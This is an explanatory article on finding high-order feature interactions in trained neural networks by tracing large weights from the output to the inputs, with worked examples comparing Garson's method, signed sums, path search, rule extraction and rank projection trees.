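# Finding high-order interactions in neural networks by tracing the largest weights from output to inputs

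## High-order interactions and where a network forms them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on examples until the function predicts some outcome well, such as a house price from a location or a diagnosis from a patient's genes. Often the outcome depends on several inputs in combination, which statisticians call an interaction. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of phenelzine and fluoxetine, two antidepressants that may cause serotonin syndrome when taken together. A network that predicts well has probably learned some of the interactions in its data, but they are spread across thousands of numbers. One family of methods tries to recover them by following the largest of those numbers from the network's output back to its inputs.

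Biologists want such groups because the effect of one gene on a disease can depend on which variants of other genes a person carries. Warrell, Mohsen and Gerstein (2018) point out in *Rank Projection Trees for Multilevel Neural Network Interpretation* that a ranking of single genes does not identify these groups. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) studied inflammatory bowel disease by training networks on genetic data from 66,280 people. They used several methods to extract candidate pairs of variants from the networks and found seven significant pairs in a follow-up test.

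### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs to the output. The inputs, or features, are the variables that describe one case: x1, x2 and so on up to xp. Between them and the output sit one or more layers of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit in the first hidden layer therefore computes

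h = ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wpxp + b),

where the w's are its weights and b its bias. A unit in the second layer does the same with the h's in place of the x's. The output is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a bias, with no ReLU. Training consists of many small changes to the weights and biases, each of which reduces the error on the example data. A path is a chain of connections that leads from an input through hidden units to the output.

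Without the ReLU, the network would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs. Each input would then contribute independently of the others, and there would be no interactions to find. With the ReLU, the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x1 + 1.5x2). If x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output from 0 to 2. If x2 is −1, the same change in x1 moves the sum from −1.5 to 0.5, so the output rises only from 0 to 0.5.

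### What counts as an interaction

Whether inputs interact comes down to whether the function splits into simpler pieces. Take a function f of p inputs and a set I of at least two of them. The set I is a non-additive interaction of f if there is no way to write f as a sum of functions, one for each member of I, such that the function for member i does not depend on xi. In symbols, no choice of functions fi gives

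f(x) = Σ fi(all inputs except xi), with the sum running over the members i of I.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) uses this definition for sets of any size, and *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) applies it to neural networks. Apart from the one input it must leave out, each piece can use every input, including those outside I, and can be arbitrarily complicated. An interaction's order is the number of inputs in it, and high-order means three or more.

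The product x1x2 is the simplest case. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds x2 to the result. If the product could be split into a sum a(x1) + b(x2), the same change would add a(1) − a(0), whatever the value of x2. The product therefore can't be split this way, and {1,2} is an interaction of order two. The function 3x1 + x2² is a sum of two main effects, which are parts of the output that each depend on one input alone. As *Function Trees* (2024) explains, when an input interacts with no other, an analyst can study its effect separately from the rest of the function.

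Tsang and colleagues illustrate the definition with

f = x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4),

which contains the pair {1,2} and the three-way interaction {2,3,4}. The pair follows from the argument just given, since the sine does not involve x1. For the triple, hold x1 fixed and take the eight points at which each of x2, x3 and x4 is either 0 or π/2. Add the values of f at the points where an odd number of the three equal π/2, and subtract the values where an even number do. Any function that ignores one of the three inputs, say x4, gives a total of zero, because the points pair off: two points that differ only in x4 have equal values and opposite signs. A sum of such functions gives zero as well. But the sine gives 3 sin(π/2) + sin(3π/2) − sin(0) − 3 sin(π), which is 3 − 1 = 2, while x1x2 ignores x3 and adds nothing. The total for f is 2, so f has no such split and {2,3,4} is an interaction.

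The set {1,2,3,4} is not an interaction, although each of its members belongs to one. The term x1x2 leaves out x3 and the sine leaves out x1, so the function already splits in the way the definition forbids. Liu and colleagues call the corresponding set in a similar function a spurious interaction. A detection method can easily report such a set by merging two real interactions that overlap.

Interaction is also unrelated to correlation. Sorokina and colleagues stress this because some authors use "interaction" for both. Two inputs may rise and fall together in the data without interacting in f, and inputs that are independent of each other may interact strongly.

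If a set of inputs is an interaction, so is every subset of two or more of those inputs. Suppose {1,2} is not an interaction of f. Then f is the sum of one function without x1 and another without x2. Each of these functions leaves out a member of {1,2,3}, so {1,2,3} is not an interaction either. So if {1,2,3} is an interaction, {1,2} must be one too, and so must {1,3} and {2,3} by the same argument, which works for sets of any size. The converse is false. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, in which all three pairs interact but the triple does not, since each term leaves out one of the three inputs.

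### The number of possible sets

Testing every possible interaction among p inputs means testing 2^p − p − 1 sets, which is all 2^p subsets except the empty set and the p single inputs. There are 11 such sets for four inputs, 1,013 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

Each test can also require a lot of computation. Sorokina and colleagues detect an interaction by training two models, one that can combine any inputs and one that cannot combine the inputs being tested, and checking whether the restricted model predicts worse. On an artificial problem with ten inputs, after dropping two that hardly mattered, they had to build a restricted model for each of the 28 remaining pairs. Analysis of variance, an older statistical method, tests pairs and sometimes triples, but Tsang and colleagues note that researchers rarely use it for sets of four or more because of the computation required.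 Running many tests also produces false positives. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,013 tests on data with no interactions would produce about fifty false positives. Another approach, the lasso, avoids separate tests by fitting a single model with a term for every candidate interaction and shrinking the unimportant terms to zero. The analyst must still write down all the terms beforehand, up to 2^p of them, and choose a mathematical form for each.

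The subset property can reduce the number of tests. Sorokina and colleagues propose testing all pairs first, then only the triples whose three pairs all passed, and so on for larger groups. They expect this to need few high-order tests in practice, because complex interactions are rare in most real datasets. That is reasonable for a dozen inputs, but the approach helps much less in genetics, where even testing all pairs is infeasible. The bowel disease data of van Hilten and colleagues contained 130,071 genetic variants after quality control, which make about 8.5 billion pairs and several hundred trillion triples.

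Geneticists call the dependence of one variant's effect on others epistasis. *Considerations in the search for epistasis* (Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the more exhaustive search methods often stop at sets of four variants, and that whether larger sets matter clinically is an open question. It also reports that searches for epistasis have so far largely failed to explain "missing heritability", the gap between a trait's heritability in twin studies and the heritability explained by adding up the separate effects of known variants. The need for high-order sets in genetics is therefore plausible but unproven.

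A neural network avoids this enumeration. One trained network can contain interactions of every order, and nobody has to list the candidate sets or choose a form for them before training. But we still have to find where in the network the interactions are.

### Interacting inputs share a hidden unit

Tsang and colleagues use a proposition about the network's wiring to describe where interactions form. They represent the network as a graph with a dot for each input and hidden unit, and an arrow for every nonzero weight, pointing from the lower layer to the higher. The graph omits the output because all the inputs normally reach it. According to the proposition, for every interaction I in the network's function, there is at least one hidden unit that all the inputs in I can reach along the arrows.

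Paths that never meet at a hidden unit can meet only at the output, where the network adds their values, and addition creates no interaction. For example, if x1 and x2 feed one hidden unit, x3 and x4 feed another, and the output is the sum of the two units, then x1 and x3 cannot interact. The general proof is by contradiction.

1. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a bias. Each of those units depends only on the inputs that can reach it.
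2. Suppose that I is an interaction, but that no hidden unit receives all the members of I. Then every unit in the last hidden layer misses at least one member.
3. Sort these units into piles, one pile for each member of I. A unit goes into the pile of the first member that it misses, so no unit lands in two piles.
4. Add up the weighted units in each pile. The total for member i's pile does not depend on xi, because no unit in that pile does. The bias is a constant and can join any pile.
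5. The output is now a sum of functions, one for each member of I, and each function leaves out its own member. By the definition, I is not an interaction, which contradicts step 2.

The proof does not use the ReLU, so the result also holds for other nonlinear functions. It does require the final step to be a plain sum. A binary classifier usually applies one more nonlinear function to turn that sum into a probability, and the proposition then covers the sum but not the probability.

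According to the proposition, inputs must share a hidden unit to interact, but they can share one without interacting. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, states that inputs sharing a hidden unit will interact with probability 1 if the non-zero weights are drawn independently from any continuous distribution, though this can fail when all the weights are positive, as they are in the network below.

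### The example network

A network with four inputs and two hidden layers is small enough to work through by hand. All its hidden units use ReLU, and all its biases are zero. The first hidden layer has three units with these weights:

| Unit | from x1 | from x2 | from x3 | from x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| h3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The second hidden layer has two:

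| Unit | from h1 | from h2 | from h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| g2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The output is y = 1.0 g1 + 0.6 g2. The inputs may be positive or negative. If they were all positive, no unit would return zero and no inputs would interact.

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1, the first layer gives h1 = 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, h2 = 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and h3 = −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0. The second layer gives g1 = 0.75 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 1.03 and g2 = 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.45. The output is 1.03 + 0.6 × 1.45 = 1.90.

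An interaction between x1 and x2 is easy to see in the output. When x3 and x4 are zero, raising x1 from 0 to 1 increases y from 0 to 3.20 if x2 is 0, but only from 0 to 0.86 if x2 is −1.

This network is simple enough to give a complete list of its interactions. No first-layer unit is ever negative and no second-layer weight is negative, so the sums inside g1 and g2 never fall below zero and the ReLU there has no effect. The network reduces to

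y = 1.56 h1 + 0.8 h2 + 0.4 h3.

Each first-layer unit combines three inputs under one ReLU, so {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} are interactions, and so are all six pairs. The other two sets of three or more inputs, {1,2,4} and {1,2,3,4}, are not interactions, because h1 leaves out x4, h2 leaves out x2 and h3 leaves out x1.

The proposition does not distinguish these two sets from the other nine, because all four inputs reach g1 and so all eleven candidate sets pass. The same happens in almost any trained network, since training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero unless something pushes it there. Even one first-layer unit with n non-zero weights allows up to 2^n sets. Tsang and colleagues write that in a network of this kind the proposition "blindly infers that all features are interacting".

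A perfect test of the definition would not be much more useful, because nine of the eleven sets are interactions. Users want to know which of them are strong. Two groups stand out in the first layer, because x1 and x2 have the large weights into h1, and x3 and x4 have the large weights into h2. The triple {1,2,3} is an interaction only because of a weight of 0.1. Methods that trace interactions through the weights therefore rank the sets by the size of the weights that connect them to the output, and they differ mainly in how they combine those weights.

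The proof does not cover ranking by size. It shows only that interacting inputs must follow nonzero connections to a common hidden unit, whereas Tsang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both write that the connections must be "strongly weighted". The stronger wording is reasonable for a single unit if its inputs vary over about the same range. If x3 enters h1 with a weight of 0.1, moving x3 by 1 shifts the sum inside h1 by 0.1, which can hardly change how h1 responds to x1 and x2. But if x3 ran into the thousands, it could dominate the unit even with a weight of 0.1.

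## Three ways to score a path through the weights

A path from the output to an input has one weight per layer, so a method that ranks paths needs a rule for combining them into one score. In the example network, the path y, g1, h1, x1 has weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

The simplest rule is to follow the incoming connection with the largest absolute weight at each unit and drop the others. From y, this leads to g1, then h1, then x1. A second rule multiplies the weights along the path, which here gives 1.0 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0. A third scores the path by its smallest weight, which here is 1.0.

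If the sum inside every hidden unit on the path is positive, raising x1 by 1 raises h1 by 2.0, which adds 3.0 to g1 and 3.0 to y. The product of the weights is therefore the part of the output's slope that comes through this path. If any ReLU on the path returns zero, the path contributes nothing, however large its weights.

The weakest link does not measure how much of a change a path passes on. A path with weights of 100 and 0.01 has a product of 1, so it passes on a change in full, yet its weakest link is 0.01. Rescaling a hidden unit (multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number) can also change the weakest link and which weight is largest, without changing the products or the network's function.

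For each input of the example network, the same path is strongest under both scores:

| Input | Strongest path | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y, g1, h1, x1 | 3.00 | 1.0 |
| x2 | y, g1, h1, x2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| x3 | y, g2, h2, x3 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| x4 | y, g2, h2, x4 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The product ranks x1 above x2, while the weakest link ties them because both paths have their smallest weight on the connection from y to g1. It ties x3 with x4 for the same reason. These ties give little information about which input matters more, but they show which inputs' paths share the same weakest connection.

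### Adding up the paths

An input usually reaches the output by many paths, and the strongest may carry only part of its effect. The older connection-weight methods therefore add up the products over all of an input's paths. For a network with two hidden layers, the sum of absolute products for input i is

A_i = Σ_j Σ_k |u_ij v_jk w_k|,

where u_ij is the weight from input i to unit j in the first hidden layer, v_jk the weight from there to unit k in the second, and w_k the weight from unit k to the output.

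In the example network, the path products from h1, h2 and h3 to the output add up to 1.56, 0.8 and 0.4, the coefficients in its reduced form. The sums for the four inputs are then:

- x1: 2.0 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 3.2
- x2: 1.5 × 1.56 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.42
- x3: 0.1 × 1.56 + 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.996
- x4: 0.8 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.12

Here x4 ranks above x3, although x3 has the stronger single path, because h3 gives x4 a second path of 0.36 and gives x3 almost nothing.

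Tsang and colleagues attribute this kind of sum to an algorithm that G. D. Garson published in 1991, which they describe as multiplying together the absolute values of the weight matrices. Garson's formula has an extra step, which Kingston, Maier and Lambert set out for a network with one hidden layer in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. If w_j is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, the calculation is as follows.

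1. Compute the absolute product for each input and hidden unit: c_ij = |u_ij w_j|.
2. Divide it by the total for that hidden unit, which gives the input's share of the unit: r_ij = c_ij / Σ_m c_mj, with the sum running over all inputs m.
3. Add up each input's shares over the hidden units, and divide by the grand total so that the results sum to 1.

In step 2, the output weight w_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output therefore counts as much as the most influential one. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* credits Garson and gives the simplified formula, which has no output weight. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* also credits Garson, but its formula multiplies each share by |w_j|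 after the division, which keeps the output weight.

The two versions can disagree about which input matters most. Both apply to the example network in its reduced form, which has a single hidden layer:

| Input | Plain sum of absolute products | Garson, output weight cancels | Garson, output weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 41.4% | 20.3% | 32.9% |
| x2 | 31.3% | 18.3% | 25.5% |
| x3 | 12.9% | 20.7% | 17.8% |
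| x4 | 14.5% | 40.7% | 23.8% |

When the output weight cancels, x4 ranks first because it accounts for most of the incoming weight of h3, the unit with the least influence on the output. This makes the score hard to defend as a measure of importance.

### Signed sums

Absolute values also hide cancellation. If an input reaches the output by one path with product +1 and another with product −1, the absolute sum is 2 and the signed sum is 0. J. D. Olden and D. A. Jackson used the signed sum in 2002. For one hidden layer, it is C_i = Σ_j u_ij w_j. It extends to several hidden layers, according to the documentation of the R package NeuralNetTools.

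The signed sum is exactly right if the hidden units apply no nonlinear function. The network is then a single weighted sum of its inputs, and its linear coefficients give each input's contribution, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains. The signed sum also did well on simulated data with known relationships. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from several methods. The average similarity was 0.92 for signed sums and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others, with Garson's algorithm last.

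That test concerned the importance of single inputs. In a search for interactions, cancellation can hide an input that interacts with others. For example, in y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), the two paths from x1 have products +1 and −1, so the signed sum for x1 is 0. But x1 and x2 interact. When x2 is 1, raising x1 from −1 to 0 raises y from 0 to 1, whereas when x2 is 0, y stays at 0 whatever x1 is. The absolute sum for x1 is 2, which at least keeps x1 among the candidates.

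A large signed sum can be misleading too. Kingston and colleagues simulated a time series in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise, and trained networks to predict it from the previous fifteen values. One network with two hidden units had signed sums of about 3.5 for the values twelve and thirteen steps back, even though those values had no effect. Its sum for the value one step back, a real cause, was 0.87. The network's prediction error was 0.542, almost the same as the 0.544 of a network with only the three correct inputs, so the misleading sums could not be detected from the error.

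Their remedy, adapted from Olden and Jackson, was to shuffle the target values, retrain the network many times on the shuffled data, and keep an input only if its signed sum exceeded 95 percent of the sums from the shuffled runs. Several rounds of pruning left the three correct inputs and no hidden units, which is the right structure for a plain weighted sum.

Olden and Jackson look for interactions at shared hidden units. As Kingston and colleagues state the criterion, inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. This is too narrow for ReLU networks. ReLU(x1 + x2) contains an interaction although both weights are positive. The example network has no negative weights, so the criterion would detect none of its nine interactions.

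Both kinds of sum score individual inputs, not groups of inputs. The 3.2 for x1 is the slope of y with respect to x1 when h1 and h2 are both positive. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 has a much smaller effect on y when x2 is −1, but we can't tell from a single number for x1 that x2 is responsible.

### Finding the strongest path

A greedy search, which follows the largest weight at each step, can miss the strongest path. Suppose y connects to a unit a with weight 1.0 and to a unit b with weight 0.9, and that the largest weight below a is 0.1 while the largest below b is 1.0. The greedy path goes through a and has a product of 0.1, while the path through b has a product of 0.9. The weakest links of the two paths are also 0.1 and 0.9, so the greedy path scores lower on both measures. In the example network, the greedy path happens to be the strongest because the largest weights in each layer form a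 connected path.

Computing every path's score would avoid the mistake, but the number of paths multiplies with every layer. A network with 100 inputs and nine hidden layers of 100 units has 10^20 paths. But it has only about 90,000 weights, and dynamic programming finds the strongest path by using each weight once.

The technique works down the network and stores, for each unit, the best product of any path from the output to that unit. The output starts with 1. For a unit u in the next layer down, the best product is

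B(u) = the largest value of B(v) × |weight between v and u|, over all units v in the layer above.

The calculation also records which v gave the largest value, so that the path can be read back afterwards. In the example network:

1. B(g1) = 1.0 and B(g2) = 0.6.
2. B(h1) is the larger of 1.0 × 1.5 and 0.6 × 0.1, which is 1.5, through g1. B(h2) is the larger of 1.0 × 0.2 and 0.6 × 1.0, which is 0.6, through g2. B(h3) is 0.3, also through g2.
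3. B(x1) = 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 and B(x2) = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, both through h1. B(x3) = 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 and B(x4) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, both through h2.

One pass gives the strongest path to every input. At each unit, the pass can keep only the strongest route, because every continuation from that unit multiplies all the routes by the same non-negative number, so a weaker route can never overtake a stronger one. The same pass finds the path whose weakest link is strongest if it takes the smaller of the two values instead of multiplying them.

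The argument fails when weights can be negative, because two negative factors make a positive product. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in networks that process graphs such as molecules. It scores each path for one particular prediction. Each step's factor depends on the lower unit's activation as well as the weight, and measures how much of the upper unit's contribution to the prediction passes down to the lower one. The algorithm first ranks paths by the absolute value of the product, then keeps those with a positive product. With suitable settings, more than half of the top paths were positive, so the search did not need to find many more paths than were wanted. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas for a search through all paths it grows exponentially.

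The same algorithm can also find the top K paths, since one is rarely enough. After finding the best path, it groups the others by the first layer, counting from the inputs, where they differ from it. It then finds the best path in each group, reusing most of the stored values, and the best of these is second overall. In the example network, the second path starts from x2 and has a product of 2.25. The best path that starts from x1 but skips h1 has a product of only 0.06, and the best that goes from x1 through h1 to g2 has 0.12. To find the third path, the algorithm splits the second path's group in the same way and again compares the best path from each group. It repeats this step until it has K paths.

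Beam search is a compromise that needs less computation. It works down from the output like the greedy method but keeps the best few partial paths at each layer instead of one. A beam of two would keep both a and b above and find the path that scores 0.9. Beam search may still miss the best path, because it may drop a path that starts with several modest weights before that path reaches a large one.

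Xiong and colleagues point out that many weak paths through single units can add up to a strong connection between two nodes of a graph. An exact search for the strongest single path can miss such a connection. Finding the largest sum over paths is harder, because the best choice in one layer depends on all the paths at once, so they approximate it.

A method also has to track where strong paths meet to group their inputs into interactions. In the example network, the top two paths meet at h1 and the next two at h2, which suggests {1,2} and {3,4}. Pooling the inputs of all four paths would give {1,2,3,4}, which is not an interaction.

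### If-then rules from large weights

Work on rule extraction in the early 1990s aimed to turn a trained network into if-then rules that a person could check. It produced groups by looking at one hidden or output unit at a time. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced KT, an algorithm that extracts rules both for and against a conclusion, and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. According to the overview *Understanding the data*, KT limits the depth of its search and uses the weights to narrow it.

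*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a similar algorithm, SUBSET, in detail. It assumes that every unit is either on (near 1) or off (near 0). Each connection then carries either its whole weight or nothing, and a unit turns on when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. For each unit, SUBSET does the following:

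1. It searches the positive weights for sets whose sum exceeds the threshold.
2. For each such set, it searches the negative weights for the smallest sets that would pull the sum back below the threshold.
3. It writes a rule that turns the unit on when all the inputs in the positive set are on and none of the negative sets is fully on.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 3 and receives weights of 2 from B, C and D and −2 from E. No single input can turn it on. Any two of B, C and D contribute 4, which is enough if E is off. All three contribute 6, which is enough even if E is on. This gives four rules, each containing a set of inputs that affect the unit jointly. The rules for an output unit refer to hidden units, whose own rules refer to the layer below, so we can follow the rules down from the output to find sets of inputs.

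The obstacle is again the number of sets, which doubles with each additional connection into a unit. For one of their problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that a search with a safe limit on rule length could still require considering more than 100,000 sets, so they limited the number of rules instead. Their alternative, MofN, relies on many weights into a unit being nearly equal. It groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, deletes groups that cannot affect the unit, readjusts the thresholds, and produces rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". The four rules above become a single rule that requires at least three of B, C, D and not-E.

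SUBSET and MofN extracted rules from networks trained on two DNA tasks. One task was to recognize promoters, the sites where a cell starts to read a gene, and the other was to recognize the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for boundaries, and these agreed with the networks on about 87 percent of the training examples. MofN produced far fewer rules, which agreed on 99 percent for promoters and 93 percent for boundaries. On new examples, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks, while SUBSET's were significantly worse.

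These results come from favourable conditions. Towell and Shavlik built the starting networks from biologists' existing rules, so each hidden unit had a known meaning before training. Both algorithms depend on that meaning changing little during training. Hidden units in a network that starts from random weights have no known meaning to begin with.

Products and weakest links also ignore a unit's threshold, and one of the MofN examples shows why it matters. A unit has four incoming weights of 1.1 and three of 6.1, and MofN reduces it to "at least two of the three" large ones. This rule is correct only if the threshold lies between 10.5, the sum of one large weight and all four small ones, and 12.2, the sum of two large ones. With a threshold of 10, one large input and the four small ones would turn the unit on, which the rule would miss.

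### Correlated weights in a genetics study

In *Artificial neural networks for linkage analysis of quantitative gene expression phenotypes*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2007) used a network's weights to look for interacting positions in the genome. They described their study as the first attempt to analyze weights explicitly for interactions. They had data on 378 pairs of siblings from 14 families. The inputs measured how much inherited DNA two siblings shared at each of 362 positions, and the outputs described how similar the siblings were in the activity of a particular gene. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units.

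To rank single positions, they summed absolute path products over both hidden layers and both outputs. For interactions, they took two positions at a time and correlated the 50 weights from one position into the first hidden layer with the 50 weights from the other. They read a strong positive correlation as a sign that the positions reinforce each other, and a strong negative one as a sign that they counteract or complement each other. Their reasoning starts from the extreme case where every weight from the second input is c times the corresponding weight from the first, so every hidden unit receives the two inputs only in the combination x1 + c x2.

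For the gene TGIF, a position on chromosome 1 had a correlation of 0.961 with one on chromosome 15 and −0.896 with one on chromosome 9. A simple tabulation of the sibling pairs showed patterns in the expected directions, but in a standard statistical test, adding an interaction term did not significantly improve the model's fit.

The measure itself is also doubtful. Two inputs can have perfectly correlated weights without interacting, as in a network that computes only x1 + x2. Inputs that are correlated with each other can also have correlated weights. For a second gene, ZP3, the highest correlation that Liu, Duan and colleagues found for their main position on chromosome 7 was with a nearby position on the same chromosome, and siblings who share one stretch of DNA tend to share neighbouring stretches too.

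The example network also shows that the correlation between two inputs' weights can be misleading. The weights of x1 and x2 into the three first-layer units have a correlation of 0.99, which fits their strong interaction. But the correlation for x3 and x4, the other prominent pair, is only 0.19, because x4 also has a large weight into h3. For x1 and x4 it is −0.96, which would count as strong evidence of an antagonistic effect but arises only because their large weights lead to different units. The one unit they share is h2, where x1 has a weight of 0.1. Three units are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the same thing can happen with fifty, because inputs that use separate sets of units get a negative correlation even though they have little opportunity to interact.

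The results also varied with training. Liu, Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis of TGIF three times, each time averaging over five networks. The first run supported all three positions that conventional methods had found, the second supported only the one on chromosome 9, and the third supported those on chromosomes 9 and 15.

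## Following the largest weights from the output down: rank projection trees

The simplest way to read groups off the weights is to start at the output and follow the largest incoming weights at each unit down to the inputs. In the example network, the largest weight into y comes from g1 (1.0), and the largest into g1 comes from h1 (1.5). The largest weights into h1 are 2.0 from x1 and 1.5 from x2, compared with 0.1 from x3 and 0 from x4, so this branch gives the group {1,2}. The other weight into y is 0.6, from g2. From g2, the trace goes to h2 (1.0) and then to x3 and x4, whose weights of 1.0 and 0.8 are far above the 0.1 from x1. This branch gives {3,4}.

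The trace works well here. Both sets are interactions, and the products of the four paths add up to 6.33, which is 82 percent of the sum of absolute products over all paths in the network. The trace also keeps the two sets separate because it reports one for each first-layer unit.

But the method requires choosing how many weights to keep at each unit. The trace above kept two at y, one at each of g1 and g2, and two at each of h1 and h2, numbers chosen only because of the gaps between the large and small weights. Keeping two everywhere would also reach h3, which adds the set {2,4}, although x2 has a weight of only 0.2 there. If the trace kept three at each first-layer unit, the sets would grow to {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. All of these sets are interactions too, so the definition doesn't determine how many weights to keep. In a trained network with hundreds of weights into each unit, there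 may be no clear gap.

Warrell and colleagues' rank projection tree keeps the same number of connections at every unit, and this number is set in advance. The tree takes connections from both ends of the ranking, because an input that lowers the output can matter as much as one that raises it.

### Building the tree

The tree depends on the choice of a whole number B, the "half branching factor", and a ranking function. For a given unit, the ranking function orders the units of a lower layer by their score with respect to it. Units near the top should raise the given unit's activity, and units near the bottom should lower it. In their experiments, Warrell and colleagues used the signed weight as the score, so the ranking runs from the most positive weight to the most negative.

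The construction is as follows.

1. The root of the tree maps to the network's output.
2. Rank the units in the next layer down with respect to the output. The top B and the bottom B become the root's 2B children. The top ones get the branching indices 1, 2, …, B, counting down from first place, and the bottom ones get −1, −2, …, −B, counting up from last place.
3. Do the same at each child, ranking the layer below with respect to that child's unit, and continue down to the inputs.

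Each tree node then has an address, which is the list of indices that leads to it from the root. The address [1, −2], for example, means the top-ranked unit below the output, and then the second-to-last unit in that unit's own ranking. If φ is the map from tree nodes to units, the rule is

φ([ ]) = the output,

φ([b1, …, bl]) = the unit in layer l with place bl in the ranking for φ([b1, …, b(l−1)]),

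where layers count downward from the output and a negative index b means place N + b + 1 in a layer of N units. In a layer of 100 units, −1 is place 100 and −2 is place 99. B must be less than half the number of units in each layer, which keeps the top and bottom picks from overlapping. Several tree nodes can map to the same unit, since a unit may rank high for more than one unit above it.

Every tree node t has a positive and a negative set of inputs. For each leaf below t, multiply the branching indices on the way from t to the leaf. The leaf's input goes into the positive set if the product is positive and into the negative set if it is negative. In symbols,

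S⁺(t) = the inputs φ([t, b(l+1), …, bL]) for which b(l+1) × … × bL > 0,

and S⁻(t) is the same with < 0. Here L is the number of steps from the output to the inputs, one more than the number of hidden layers. The reasoning is that lowering something that itself lowers the output will raise the output, so two steps through the bottom of a ranking cancel.

The sets can overlap, and the same input can be in both sets of one node. Warrell and colleagues present overlap as an advantage over weighted gene coexpression network analysis (WGCNA), a common method that sorts genes into modules with similar patterns of activity. WGCNA puts each gene in only one module and forms the modules without regard to the disease under study.

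The tree can also rank single inputs. A leaf with address [b1, …, bL] gets the score

c = (|b1| + … + |bL|) × (the product of the signs of b1, …, bL).

An input's priority is then the sum, average, maximum or minimum of the scores of all leaves that map to it, using either signed or absolute values, or simply the number of such leaves. A small absolute score means the path went through the extreme places in each ranking. With B = 2 and three steps, the absolute score runs from 3 to 6. The sum is hard to interpret because an input at the end of two of the best possible paths gets 3 + 3 = 6, the same as an input whose only path went through second place at every step.

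### The tree on the example network

The example network has only two units in its second hidden layer, so it is strictly too small even for B = 1. But the top and bottom picks still differ everywhere, and the tree is small enough to list in full:

| Address | Path | Input | Sign | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | y, g1, h1 | x1 | + | 3.00 |
| [1, 1, −1] | y, g1, h1 | x4 | − | 0 |
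| [1, −1, 1] | y, g1, h3 | x4 | − | 0.12 |
| [1, −1, −1] | y, g1, h3 | x1 | + | 0 |
| [−1, 1, 1] | y, g2, h2 | x3 | − | 0.60 |
| [−1, 1, −1] | y, g2, h2 | x2 | + | 0 |
| [−1, −1, 1] | y, g2, h1 | x1 | + | 0.12 |
| [−1, −1, −1] | y, g2, h1 | x4 | − | 0 |

The root's positive set is {1,2} and its negative set is {3,4}. These match the groups from the plain trace, but only by coincidence. The tree reaches x2 only through h2, where x2 has a weight of zero. It omits the weight of 1.5 from x2 to h1 because x2 ranks second among the inputs to h1, and B = 1 keeps only the first and last. Half of the eight paths contain a weight of zero. Together, the eight paths account for 50 percent of the network's sum of absolute products, compared with 82 percent for the four paths of the plain trace.

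The label "negative" is also wrong, because no weight in the network is negative, so raising x3 or x4 can never lower y. The lowest-ranked weight is the smallest one, which may still be zero or positive. This error should be uncommon in a wide network, where a unit normally has many negative incoming weights and its two lowest are almost certainly negative. It matters for narrow layers and for networks with mostly positive weights.

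If the last step used B = 2 instead, the positive set would be {1,2} at h1 and {3,4} at h2, this time because of the large weights. The tree's nodes just above the inputs therefore correspond to the plain trace. Nodes higher up pool the sets of several hidden units.

### What the tree can and cannot find

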